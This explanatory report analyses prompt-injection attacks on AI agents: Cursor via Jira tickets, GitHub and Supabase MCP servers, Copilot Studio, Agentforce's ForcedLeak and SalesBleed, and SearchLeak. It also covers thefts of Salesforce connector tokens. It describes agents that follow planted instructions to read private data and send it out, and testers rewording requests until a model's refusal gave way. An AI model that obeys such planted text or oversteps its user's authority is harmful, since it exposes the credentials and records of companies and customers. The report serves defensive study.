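Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* post on Jira reports two tests. In the first, Cursor refused a ticket's request to search the code repository for API keys because it violated good security practice. When the researcher reworded the ticket so that it no longer mentioned API keys, Cursor found an access token in the repository and leaked it. Cursor could send a secret out by requesting a web page or by commenting on the ticket, and the company's software might copy that comment back to the customer.

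The second test targeted dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service, which the researcher had planted in a file on the developer's computer, outside the repository. Cursor rejected several attempts before a disguised one worked, and a setting called External-File Protection did not prevent Cursor from reading the file. The researcher had left Cursor's automatic mode off, so Cursor prepared the request and waited for approval. Zenity Labs says Cursor would have sent the credentials automatically with the mode on, which is likely, though the test did not show it.

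The refusals show that training helped, though an attacker can test different wordings on their own copy of Cursor until one works. Zenity reported the problem on 27 June 2025. Cursor's team replied three days later that it was a known issue, and recommended connecting only to servers with trusted content and listing sensitive files for the agent to ignore. The first recommendation is hard to follow for a company whose ticketing system takes in customers' email. The same weakness remained a year later. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the security firm Tenet claimed in June 2026 that planted error reports had led coding assistants at more than 100 organizations to run its harmless test code.

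Zenity's August presentation also included an attack that made Einstein, Salesforce's assistant, alter customer records. Outsiders can create support cases through a company's web forms, and when a sales employee asks about recent cases, the text of those cases enters Einstein's context. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, in the demonstration Einstein replaced customers' email addresses with ones at a domain the attacker controlled, so later messages to those customers would go to the attacker. Salesforce said it fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025, but in September another vendor reported that planted web-form text could extract data through Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents.

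### GitHub and Supabase: one connector to read and to write

The attack on Cursor depended on a chain linking a support desk, Jira, an editor and the developer's files. Two earlier demonstrations each needed only one connector.

GitHub's official MCP server lets an assistant work with a user's code repositories. Anyone can open an issue, usually a bug report or a question, in a public repository. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a Swiss firm that sells security tools for agents, describes a test in which an issue contained planted instructions. The user asked Claude 4 Opus, in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the repository's open issues. The model read the planted issue, opened the user's private repositories and described their contents in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary and plans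 to move abroad, which Invariant had made up for the test.

Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent reached the private repositories because the server works through the user's account. The user was entitled to read those repositories and to write in the public one, so the server had no bug in the ordinary sense. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem through server changes alone, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. Invariant sells software that can enforce such a rule, but the rule would have stopped this theft regardless of who enforced it.

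Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would prevent the attack, but that the researchers suspected, without giving figures, that many users chose "always allow". This is plausible, since reading the issues took several calls and almost every confirmation in normal work is for something harmless.

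GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would check calls to public repositories for exposed credentials and, by default, block any calls that contained them. In December, GitHub (2025) added filters that remove hidden text from issues and pull requests, and an optional "lockdown mode" for public repositories that withholds content written by people who lack permission to change the code.

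Only the last of these closely fits Invariant's attack. A scanner for exposed keys would miss a salary, because a salary is not a credential. The planted instructions, quoted in Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited*, were ordinary prose that did not need hiding. Lockdown mode would have kept the stranger's issue from the model, but it would also have withheld genuine bug reports from strangers, which are a large part of what an open project's issues are for. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* describes a later flaw in the mode. A server shared by several people could store the result of a check made with the first user's token and apply it to everyone, so a later user's agent might receive text that the mode should have blocked.

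Supabase, which provides databases for applications, had a similar problem with its MCP server. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a case that the firm General Analysis constructed, in which a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, filed by an attacker, contains instructions to read a table of integration tokens, the credentials that an application uses to reach other services. The agent reads the table and adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can see them.

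Databases like this can use row-level security to restrict which rows an account may read. General Analysis's agent connected through an account called `service_role`, which was exempt from those restrictions. A customer's own account could not have opened the token table, but text from the customer led the agent to open it through `service_role`.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes that the server "bypasses" row-level security. The database still enforces its rules, and the connection merely had higher privileges. This correctly identifies where the fault lay, but it doesn't help a user whose tokens end up in the ticket. Supabase also wrote that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

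Supabase wrapped query results in warnings that told the model not to follow instructions inside them, and tested these even on weaker models. The warnings reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. A read-only mode prevents the agent from writing tokens into a ticket, and Willison credits it with removing the attacker's way of getting data out in this case. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in that mode, because the agent can read private data and may have other tools to send it with.

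Supabase mainly advised against ever connecting an agent directly to production data, the live records of real customers. It conceded in the same post that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database. These people are the most likely to need the advice, but they can't easily follow it without a test database.

### A customer who asked for other people's bookings

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test on a travel agent that Tenable built in Copilot Studio. The agent could create, look up and change bookings in a SharePoint list. Tenable filled the list with invented customers and card numbers, gave the agent restrictive instructions, and then posed as a customer in the chat, without planting any text.

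The agent at first refused to list its tools, but complied when the testers reworded the question. They then asked for the reservations under three consecutive numbers and received the card details for all three. Tenable had deliberately given the agent a tool that returned only one record per call. The agent called it three times and put the results in a single message.

Limiting the tool to one record per call gave little protection, because it accepted any reservation number and nothing outside the model checked whether the booking belonged to the person in the chat. Tenable describes its test as prompt injection. That term fits the request for the tools, but the theft of the card details needed no trick, as Tenable notes. A website that showed any booking to anyone who typed its number would have the same fault, and web developers have known how to prevent it for decades.

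The customer could also change the price, because the agent's permission to edit reservations, granted so that people could change their dates, included the price field. The testers reduced a $1,000 charge to zero. Tenable set up this agent itself, so the case illustrates how a builder can misconfigure an agent but not how often this happens. Tenable reported no change by Microsoft.

### The lethal trifecta

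Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, wrote that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He counts web requests, images and clickable links as external communication, so an agent can meet the third condition without an email tool.

| Case | Where the hostile text entered | Whose credential or access fetched the data | What came back | How it left | What changed afterwards |
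|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio replica | Email to an open mailbox | The agent's stored Salesforce connection | Dozens of CRM records; an internal file of about ten rows | Email to the attacker | Microsoft's fix of April 2025, apparently a filter on incoming text |
| EchoLeak | Email to an employee | The employee's | Sensitive text from the assistant's context | Image request by way of Microsoft Teams | Microsoft's server-side fix, May 2025 |
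| ChatGPT with Google Drive | Document that the user uploaded or received | The user's Drive authorization | API keys | Image request to cloud storage | OpenAI's block on the technique, then stricter rules for addresses |
| Cursor with Jira | Support email copied into a ticket | The developer's access to local files | An access token; dummy cloud credentials | Web request or ticket comment | No fix reported; advice to users |
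| GitHub MCP server | Issue in a public repository | The user's GitHub account | Contents of private repositories | Public pull request | Scan for credentials, removal of hidden text, optional lockdown mode |
| Supabase MCP server | Support ticket | The `service_role` account | Integration tokens | New message in the ticket | Advice to use read-only mode and test data |
| Tenable's travel agent | The customer's own chat message | The agent's SharePoint connection | Dummy card details from three bookings | The chat reply | No fix reported; advice to builders |

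The first six cases have all three elements. Willison worried most about MCP because it encourages users to combine tools from different makers, none of whom can see the whole combination. The Cursor attack involved such a combination, but the GitHub and Supabase servers each supplied all three elements alone, as Willison pointed out. The number of connectors is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

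Tenable's travel agent fits the rule only loosely. The untrusted content was the user's question and the data left through the agent's answer, so any public chatbot that can read private records would meet the rule automatically. The rule therefore doesn't distinguish safe designs from dangerous ones for such agents. Their safety depends on whether each lookup checks who is asking.

Willison wrote that vendors had usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT, and Supabase's read-only mode has that effect in the case above. Microsoft seems instead to have filtered the incoming text in Copilot Studio. Willison distrusts such filters because an attacker can keep trying until something passes. GitHub's lockdown mode also filters incoming text, but by author, so it does not have to guess whether a passage is malicious.

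He advised users to avoid the full combination. A customer-service agent cannot avoid it, since its job is to read strangers' mail, look up their records and write to someone about them, but each element can be narrowed. The replica only needed to email colleagues, so a fixed list of internal recipients, enforced by ordinary code, would have stopped both the list of tools and the Salesforce records from reaching the attacker, without having to detect the planted text.

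The attack on Einstein would have worked despite that restriction, because it changed addresses inside the CRM and employees then sent the messages themselves. An agent that can read hostile text and edit records can do damage before any data leaves, so a check for the trifecta should count editing a customer's contact details as a possible exfiltration route.

The three elements also don't indicate how much an attacker can take. EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio replica both had all three, but only EchoLeak was limited to one employee's permissions.

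## August 2025 to mid-2026: stolen connector tokens used to search CRMs for secrets

Researchers staged the CRM agent attacks described above, mostly against systems they had built themselves. In August 2025, thieves took real customer records from many companies' Salesforce systems at once. They used the stored tokens of Drift, an AI chat product, and did not need to send its model a message. Over the following ten months, thieves used the tokens of two more software vendors in the same way.

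### Access tokens and refresh tokens

A company that connects an outside application to its CRM usually goes through the OAuth procedure once:

1. The application sends an administrator to the CRM's own sign-in page.
2. The administrator enters a password, completes multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) and approves the scopes.
3. The CRM gives the application an access token and usually also a refresh token.
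4. The application attaches the access token to each request for data. When that token expires, often within hours, the application exchanges the refresh token for a new one.

A refresh token lets a connector keep working for months with nobody signed in. Many services require the application's own secret key as well as the refresh token before they issue a new access token, so a thief may need to steal both.

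Multi-factor authentication happens only in the second step. Someone who has copied the tokens starts at the fourth, where the CRM accepts the token because it is genuine and current. The CRM doesn't ask for the password or phone code again, so strengthening either doesn't help. Monitoring for suspicious sign-ins also fails, because the thief doesn't sign in. Microsoft (2026) found that thieves using vendors' connections had exported CRM records in bulk "without generating traditional sign-in anomalies".

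### How the thieves reached Drift's tokens

Companies put Drift's chatbot on their websites and connected it to their CRM. Salesloft, the sales software company that owns Drift, kept the tokens for customers' connections in Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment.

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page for updates on the incident, traces the theft to its GitHub account. Between March and June 2025, an intruder downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated for Salesloft, found that the intruder had also copied secrets from environment variables, the settings a program reads from the system it runs on.

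In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or moved from there to AWS. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for the move to AWS. Salesloft managed the secrets for deploying its software in GitHub, so control of GitHub could lead to control of AWS. This fits Mandiant's finding about copied secrets, although Salesloft has not said which secret gave access to AWS.

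SpecterOps also points out that most customers probably thought of Drift as just an approved application within Salesforce. But their tokens were in Salesloft's cloud, so the safety of their CRM records depended partly on how well Salesloft guarded its GitHub account.

### Searching support cases for keys

The thieves began querying customers' Salesforce systems by 8 August 2025 and continued until at least 18 August. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the thefts, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) wrote that the thieves first counted customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. They then fetched users' details and the cases themselves, in one example up to 10,000 at a time. One of the sample queries that Salesloft published collected the subject, description and comments of each case, and another searched a field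 in the cases for known patterns of secrets.

Larsen and colleagues judged that the main aim was to harvest credentials. After exporting the data, the thieves searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud service for storing and analysing large amounts of data. Long-term AWS keys are easy to search for because they all begin with the same four letters. The thieves also deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect Salesforce's logs, so customers could still see what the thieves had queried.

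On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft said, incorrectly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that had been connected to Drift, not for other accounts at the same company. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

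Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally by replacing Drift's own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, one service at a time. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The Hacker News reported that only 22 companies had publicly confirmed by early September that the theft affected them. Google's figure estimates how many organizations were exposed and may include some that lost nothing. The count of 22 is too low, because few companies voluntarily disclose a theft in the first weeks.

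### Copied secrets still work after the token is revoked

Revoking a token stops further queries but doesn't protect secrets in records that a thief has already copied. An AWS key in a copied support case keeps working until its owner replaces it, and the owner may not remember that it was there. Larsen and colleagues therefore told companies to search their own CRM records for secrets and replace any they found, as well as replacing the tokens used with Drift. Some of those keys belong to customers who pasted them into a request for help, so customers may also need to replace keys.

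Months later, attackers were still using the data they had copied. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) quotes Cory Michal of AppOmni, a cloud application security vendor. He wrote that Salesforce had cut off the original tokens, but that attackers appeared to have taken API keys and other secrets that would stay valid until each customer replaced them. In January 2026, the food-delivery company Grubhub confirmed a data breach and extortion demands. The news site BleepingComputer reported that the attackers had used data from the Drift theft.

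The August theft may also have led to a theft through Gainsight, which sells software for keeping track of customers that connects to Salesforce. Gainsight had used Drift, and it confirmed that the August theft had exposed business contact details and the contents of support cases. Thieves then used tokens for Gainsight's own connection to enter other companies' Salesforce systems. FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, dated the unauthorized access to between 23 October and 19 November 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025), Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce instances, each belonging to one customer.

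TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reported a claim by a member of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for extortion, that it had broken into Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft. If true, the attackers used one vendor's customer records to get the next vendor's tokens, but the investigation did not support the claim. Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, wrote that on 20 November someone claiming to be behind the attack emailed Mandiant a file of 285 Salesforce tokens for the Gainsight connection. Investigators from Mandiant and the security firm CrowdStrike could not determine where the tokens had come from, and found no evidence that they came from Gainsight's systems.

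Gainsight's logs went back one year, so they covered the months after the Drift theft. They showed no trace of anyone copying the tokens, which counts against the group's story but doesn't disprove it. Someone might also have copied the tokens before the logs began, in which case tokens more than a year old still gave access to customers' CRMs.

### Klue: an unused credential from an abandoned project

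Klue, a Canadian company, sells intelligence about business competitors and connects to its customers' sales systems. In June 2026, an attacker got into Klue's systems with a credential that, according to Huntress (2026), Klue had created for a prototype integration and later abandoned. Huntress is a security vendor that lost data in the theft. NHI Mgmt Group (2026) reports that Klue had given the credential to a third party in 2022 for a limited pilot.

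Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) identifies the credential as a GitHub personal access token, which lets its holder work with a company's code without a password. On 11 June, the attacker used it to add code to the service that ran Klue's connections to other companies' systems. The added code collected customers' access and refresh tokens. CrowdStrike could not determine how the attacker obtained the GitHub token.

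Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and that morning Klue shut down the affected part of its service and replaced the OAuth credentials. This was much faster than the response to the Drift theft but still too late, because Microsoft dates CRM queries through the Klue connection to 11 June. Klue's connections also reached Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and several other services, though victims reported thefts only from Salesforce and Gong, which records and analyses sales calls.

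The thieves seem to have exported everything they could reach in Huntress's Salesforce account. One file, named after the payment company Stripe, held little more than dates because Huntress had installed its Stripe integration but never used it. Huntress lost business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, but no passwords. On 16 June, its staff received emails giving the company 48 hours to get in touch. A new extortion group calling itself Icarus later published the data.

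The thieves in the Klue case thus tried to extort money with the customer records themselves, and Huntress's account doesn't mention a search for keys like the one in the Drift case. The stolen data could still have contained credentials. FINRA's *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) lists support case data among what the thieves took from Klue's customers, and the Drift thieves searched support cases for credentials.

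According to FINRA, more than a dozen organizations had confirmed that the theft affected them, including the password manager LastPass and the security firms BeyondTrust and Tanium. Klue has not published a victim count. A second extortion group claimed 195 victims, which nobody has verified.

### Microsoft's three paths, later two

On 13 July 2026, Microsoft published an account of a year of thefts from Salesforce customers by attackers whose methods resembled those of ShinyHunters. The Hacker News (2026) described three paths in the post:

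- **Phone calls.** Attackers posing as IT support persuaded employees to authorize an application that looked like Data Loader, Salesforce's tool for moving records in bulk. The attackers controlled the application, so the CRM issued valid tokens directly to them.
- **Vendors' tokens.** Attackers broke into a software vendor and used its customers' tokens, as in the Drift, Gainsight and Klue thefts.
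- **Guest access.** Some companies had misconfigured their public Salesforce sites so that visitors could read records without signing in.

RH-ISAC's *ShinyHunters Abusing OAuth to Compromise SaaS Apps* (2026), a summary from a group of retail and hospitality companies that share threat information, lists the same three paths. By 16 July, however, Microsoft had revised its post to describe only two, dropping guest access. Microsoft notes in the revised version that two of the reported network addresses belonged to a researcher studying attacks. It did not connect that correction to the dropped path, but it may well have first mistaken the researcher's tests for theft. The revised post still lists alerts for suspicious guest activity, so Microsoft evidently still considers open guest access a danger, but the post is no longer good evidence that these attackers used it.

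The phone calls are another way around multi-factor authentication. The employee completes every check and then approves the wrong application, so the attacker doesn't have to sign in. Attackers stole data from one of Google's Salesforce instances this way in June 2025, though The Hacker News reports that most of it was public business contact information.

Microsoft found no flaw in Salesforce. It recommended monitoring what connected applications do, such as how much data they query and whether they call from a new address. Microsoft sells a product that does this and announced improvements to it in the same post. The advice is still sound, because a stolen token leaves little to detect at sign-in. However, an alert about a bulk export may arrive only after most of the data has been stolen.

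### Which defences would have mattered

The thieves who stole data through Drift, Gainsight and Klue bypassed the model, so they did not need prompt injection. None of the defences built around the model would have stopped them, including better training, filters on its input and output, and asking users to confirm tool calls. Checking the permissions of the employee making a request would not have helped either, because the requests did not come from an employee.

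Drift's AI was also incidental to the theft. Gainsight and Klue do not mainly sell chatbots, and their customers' tokens were just as useful to a thief. But every connector a company adds to an assistant can leave another token stored with a vendor.

Okta's experience suggests that access controls can block stolen tokens. The identity-software company wrote in *First Drift, now Gainsight* that the thieves had its Drift tokens too and tried to use them, but that its controls stopped them. Okta sells access-control products, so it has an interest in saying so, but the idea can be checked against Salesloft's own advice. Genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of network addresses, while most of the thieves' known addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. A CRM that accepted Drift's token only from the listed addresses would have rejected queries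 from those Tor addresses.

The same rule might have done less against the Klue attacker, who was running code inside Klue's service. Salesforce's alert described suspicious activity from that service, so some of the queries may have come from an address that customers would have approved. Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens would limit how long a thief could run queries and which records they could return, wherever the queries came from.

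If support cases had contained no secrets, the Drift attackers would have failed in their main purpose even with the stolen tokens. A company can keep its own keys in a credential vault, but that doesn't stop customers from pasting keys into support tickets, so the company also has to scan the tickets.

Klue could have prevented the theft by deleting one GitHub token when the pilot ended. Microsoft's product can now flag applications connected to Salesforce that nobody has used for 90 days, but it would not have revealed Klue's old token. Klue's customers could disconnect Klue from their CRMs, but they could not find or delete the token themselves.

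## September 2025 to September 2026: repeated flaws and fixes in CRM agents

While thieves were copying Salesforce records with tokens stolen from vendors, three security firms reported that a stranger could reach similar records through Salesforce's Agentforce by filling in a web form. Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak in September 2025, Capsule Security disclosed PipeLeak in April 2026, and Zenity disclosed SalesBleed in September 2026. Salesforce patched all three flaws, but none of the patches it described stopped an agent from reading text submitted by strangers.

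The form is Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature that companies put on their public websites. Salesforce stores whatever visitors type as leads, the records of possible customers. Companies want to hear from people they don't know, so they can't require visitors to sign in first. Before agents, a hostile instruction in a lead did little harm because a salesperson would have found it odd and ignored it, but an agent that processes the lead may follow the instruction.

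### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the approved list

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity and affected any organization that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma has a commercial interest in such findings. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* notes that the company had recently raised $100 million for its agent-security platform.

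Noma put instructions in the form, and Salesforce stored them with the lead. When an agent later processed the lead, the instructions could make it collect CRM data and send it out through an image address, the method Rehberger had shown in 2023.

Salesforce's defence against this was a Content Security Policy, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images and other content. Willison (2025) explains that the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered that domain. Because it was on the list, the browser allowed requests to it, and lead data appeared in their server logs.

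Salesforce first corrected the list, then added Trusted URLs, a mechanism that prevents agents from producing links to domains that are not on an approved list. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* dates the fixes to 8 September, six weeks after Noma's report, and adds that Salesforce secured the expired domain. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

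These changes blocked the route for sending data out, but they didn't stop an agent from following instructions in a lead or reduce the number of records it could query. To address some of the remaining risk, Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for suspicious submissions, check what outsiders type into every field, and run injection detection on those fields, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The search is worthwhile even after the patch, because a lead planted earlier stays in the CRM until someone deletes it.

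### PipeLeak and ShareLeak: two more public forms

Capsule Security's April 2026 findings covered both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Claw Times, a news site that relies on other outlets' reporting, describes PipeLeak as closely related to ForcedLeak. In PipeLeak, text entered in a public lead form, with no login, took control of an Agentforce agent, which then retrieved CRM data with a lead-lookup function.

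The agent's job was to handle new leads, so it needed that function to read them and would have been useless without it. But a company could reasonably decide that the agent didn't need to read *other people's* leads while handling one person's submission.

ShareLeak, the Copilot Studio flaw, let attackers plant prompts through a SharePoint form. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that these prompts could override what the agent was supposed to do and make it send data to a server the attacker controlled. Microsoft had fixed Zenity's attack on a Copilot Studio agent a year earlier, but that attack used email.

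Microsoft gave ShareLeak an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, CVE-2026-21520. The US government's vulnerability database rated the attack as low in complexity and requiring no privileges. According to Claw Times, Capsule called Microsoft's decision to issue the entry "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. EchoLeak had also received an entry, but it was a flaw in a finished assistant that Microsoft had configured itself.

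Both companies issued patches, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Five months later, the same kind of form again gave attackers a way into Agentforce.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

In June 2026, the data-security company Varonis disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that an attacker could exploit by sending an employee a link, without needing a form or an email for Copilot to read. The Next Web reports that the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. One click could expose the employee's emails, calendar entries and indexed files.

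SearchLeak chained three weaknesses in Copilot's enterprise search. In the first, which Varonis calls Parameter-to-Prompt, text in a link's address becomes a prompt for the assistant. A service that trusts its users' prompts is poorly protected against this, because the prompt seems to come from the user.

The exposed material included security codes, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. These codes are credentials, although most expire quickly. An attacker who has an employee's password and can read a new code from the inbox may be able to sign in as that employee.

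Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) critical on its own scale but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on the common CVSS scale, because the victim had to click a link. The US vulnerability database lists it at 7.5, based on an assessment that the attack needed no action from the user. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an attack that starts with a click. Still, Microsoft's lower score offers little reassurance, because employees routinely click links to familiar Microsoft addresses.

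### SalesBleed: past the new defence

Zenity's September 2026 attack started with Web-to-Lead again and went through Trusted URLs, the defence Salesforce built after ForcedLeak. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describes three separate problems.

The first flaw was in the address check, which mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences. When an employee asked Agentforce to process a recent lead, the planted text led the agent to read other records and put data from them into an image address. The browser then requested the image. Even after the request had been sent, Agentforce could show the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content. This message is worse than none, because an employee who believes the leak was blocked has no reason to report it.

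Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, describes the data exfiltration as DNS-based. DNS translates domain names into network addresses. A lookup can send the name to a server run by the domain's owner, so data hidden in the name may leak even if the page never loads.

The second problem was in Slack, which automatically requests a linked page to show a preview. A link containing CRM data therefore leaked the data as soon as the agent posted it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, had published an entry on the same kind of leak in July 2025, eleven months before Zenity reported SalesBleed to Salesforce. The entry, *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), describes a leak through a Slack connector that Anthropic no longer maintained.

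The third problem was that Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking the employee to confirm, and the reply didn't clearly show who had caused it. A stranger could therefore use a form entry to make the company's own agent send a phishing message to the employee's colleagues. This didn't require any data to leave the company.

In its demonstration, Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. The agent's general query tool could retrieve more, including, Zenity said, accounts and contacts in a typical deployment. It could reach a wider range of data than the lead lookup in PipeLeak. A company that connects a general query tool to an agent for handling leads gives every website visitor a chance to use that tool.

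The reports differ on whose permissions the agent used. Antipov wrote that it could read records that the employee who asked was allowed to read. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, attributes the access to the agent's own legitimate permissions. The two accounts are compatible if both limits applied in Zenity's test environment. The distinction matters to defenders because the damage depends on which employee opens the lead if the agent is limited to that employee's permissions, but not if it uses its own.

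Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Salesforce fixed the address check on 18 August, and Zenity confirmed the fix the next day. By 20 August, messages in Slack correctly showed who had sent them. By 21 September, sensitive Slack actions required the user's confirmation by default, and Zenity confirmed that its whole chain had stopped working. 三村 reported no CVE entry and no publicly confirmed use against real victims.

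The confirmation is an improvement because it protects colleagues from phishing even when the injection succeeds. But it works only if the software waits for the user's answer. Antipov mentions a flaw found that same month in Kiro, a coding tool, that could send a user's working data to an attacker before the user approved it.

### What an approved-address list can do

Salesforce's main defence against both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed was an allowlist, a list of the outside addresses that software may contact. Like the fixed list of recipients that would have protected the Copilot Studio replica, an allowlist works without detecting the planted text. If the list is correct and every outgoing request has to pass it, an attacker can't reach an unlisted address by rewording the planted instructions.

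Both conditions are harder to meet than they sound. Attackers have got around such lists in several ways, including two from 2025 that used services with good reputations:

| Why the list failed | Where it happened | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| An approved domain changed owner | ForcedLeak | Checking regularly who owns each approved domain |
| The check misread an address | SalesBleed | Making the check and the browser interpret addresses identically |
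| An approved service fetched other addresses on request | EchoLeak | Removing services that forward requests |
| Anyone could rent space at an approved address | ChatGPT with Google Drive | Approving specific content instead of a whole host |
| Another program opened the link | SalesBleed in Slack | Applying the list before the agent posts the link |

Each of these is an ordinary engineering fault that a developer can find, fix and prevent from recurring with a test, which counts in favour of allowlists. Developers can't fix a model's tendency to follow planted instructions in the same way, because nobody can list all the wordings that might trigger it.

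Zenity dates Rehberger's demonstration of the image technique on a Bing chatbot to 18 June 2023, and a version of it worked on Agentforce three years later. New products keep adding ways to display or preview content, and each new way needs the same check. A list of web addresses also can't stop an agent from sending data through an approved tool, or from changing a customer's email address in the CRM, as Einstein did in Zenity's 2025 demonstration.

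### A flaw in the product or a mistake by the customer?

Vendors have often responded to reports like these by pointing to the customer's configuration. Slack described its search of public channels as intended behaviour, and Supabase blamed the connection's high privileges rather than its own server. The argument has some merit for CRM agents too, because the customer, not Salesforce, decides whether to connect a public form to an agent, which records the agent may query, and whether it may also post in Slack. The customer also knows, or ought to know, which of its records are sensitive. A vendor that removed every risky combination of these features would also remove most of the reasons to buy an agent.

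Noma left some of the work to customers, advising them to enforce Trusted URLs and check their own form fields. Salesforce told Hackread that patches now prevented agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. It did not promise to prevent prompt injection itself, which it called "a complex and evolving area".

Researchers answer that the customers in these cases used the products as the vendors intended. Web-to-Lead is a standard feature, and processing leads is an obvious job for a sales agent. Noma's Sasi Levi told The Hacker News that agents have a "fundamentally different and expanded attack surface" compared with ordinary chat systems. Zenity said that the pattern, which is close to Willison's lethal trifecta, isn't specific to Salesforce.

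The dispute is easier to settle by asking who could have corrected each fault. Customers couldn't have corrected the expired domain or the faulty address check, which were in Salesforce's own code and settings, but they could have given the agent fewer records to query. The missing confirmation in Slack is less clear-cut, but a vendor chooses the default, and most customers will keep it. Salesforce accepted this when it made confirmation the default.

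ShareLeak received a CVE entry and SalesBleed did not, although both attacks began with text in a form and vendors patched both flaws. Many companies track flaws by their CVE numbers, so if a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers and the flaw gets no number, the people who would search old leads for planted text may never hear about it.

Noma and Zenity also have a commercial interest in flaws that no vendor can fully patch. Their demonstrations are still convincing evidence that the flaws were real, since Salesforce changed its software in response. They are much weaker evidence of how many companies had configured an agent in a way that a stranger could exploit.

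### Can the model or a filter be the guard?

If the agent could reliably recognize hostile instructions, the routes by which data can leave would not matter. Vendors often report how well model training and injection filters work as a percentage, but a high percentage can be misleading.

Suppose that a filter stops 99% of attacks and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of 100 attempts fail is $0.99^{100}$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

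$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An attacker with a script can submit 100 forms in a few minutes. After 69 attempts, it is slightly more likely than not that at least one has got through. To keep the risk over 100 attempts below 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.99% of them.

The attacker doesn't have to make every attempt, because a planted lead stays in the CRM and, as Antipov points out, each new request about it gives the instructions another chance to work. If each reading carried an independent 1% risk, the risk over ten readings of a single lead would be nearly 10%.

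Real attempts are not independent, however, and the error can go in either direction. Take an extreme filter that always misses one wording in a hundred and always catches the other 99. Its success rate against a random wording is 99%, but what happens next depends on the attacker:

- Someone who submits one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, because the filter gives the same answer every time.
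- Someone who submits 100 wordings chosen at random has the 63% chance from the formula.
- Someone who has already found a wording that passes needs one attempt and will succeed.

The formula therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who only repeats one text. More generally, let $q$ be the chance that a particular wording passes on any one try. If $q$ varies between wordings, repeating one of them $n$ times succeeds with an average probability of

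$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-q)^n\right] \leq 1 - \left(1-\mathbb{E}[q]\right)^n,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over wordings. The right-hand side is the figure that assumes independence. Variation between wordings makes blind repetition less effective, but it also gives a skilled attacker something to search for.

Skilled attackers are the main concern because they can test wordings on their own copy of an agent. A wording that works in the test can still fail against the target, whose agent may have other tools and instructions. But an attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt through a public form fails, and can change the text and submit it again.

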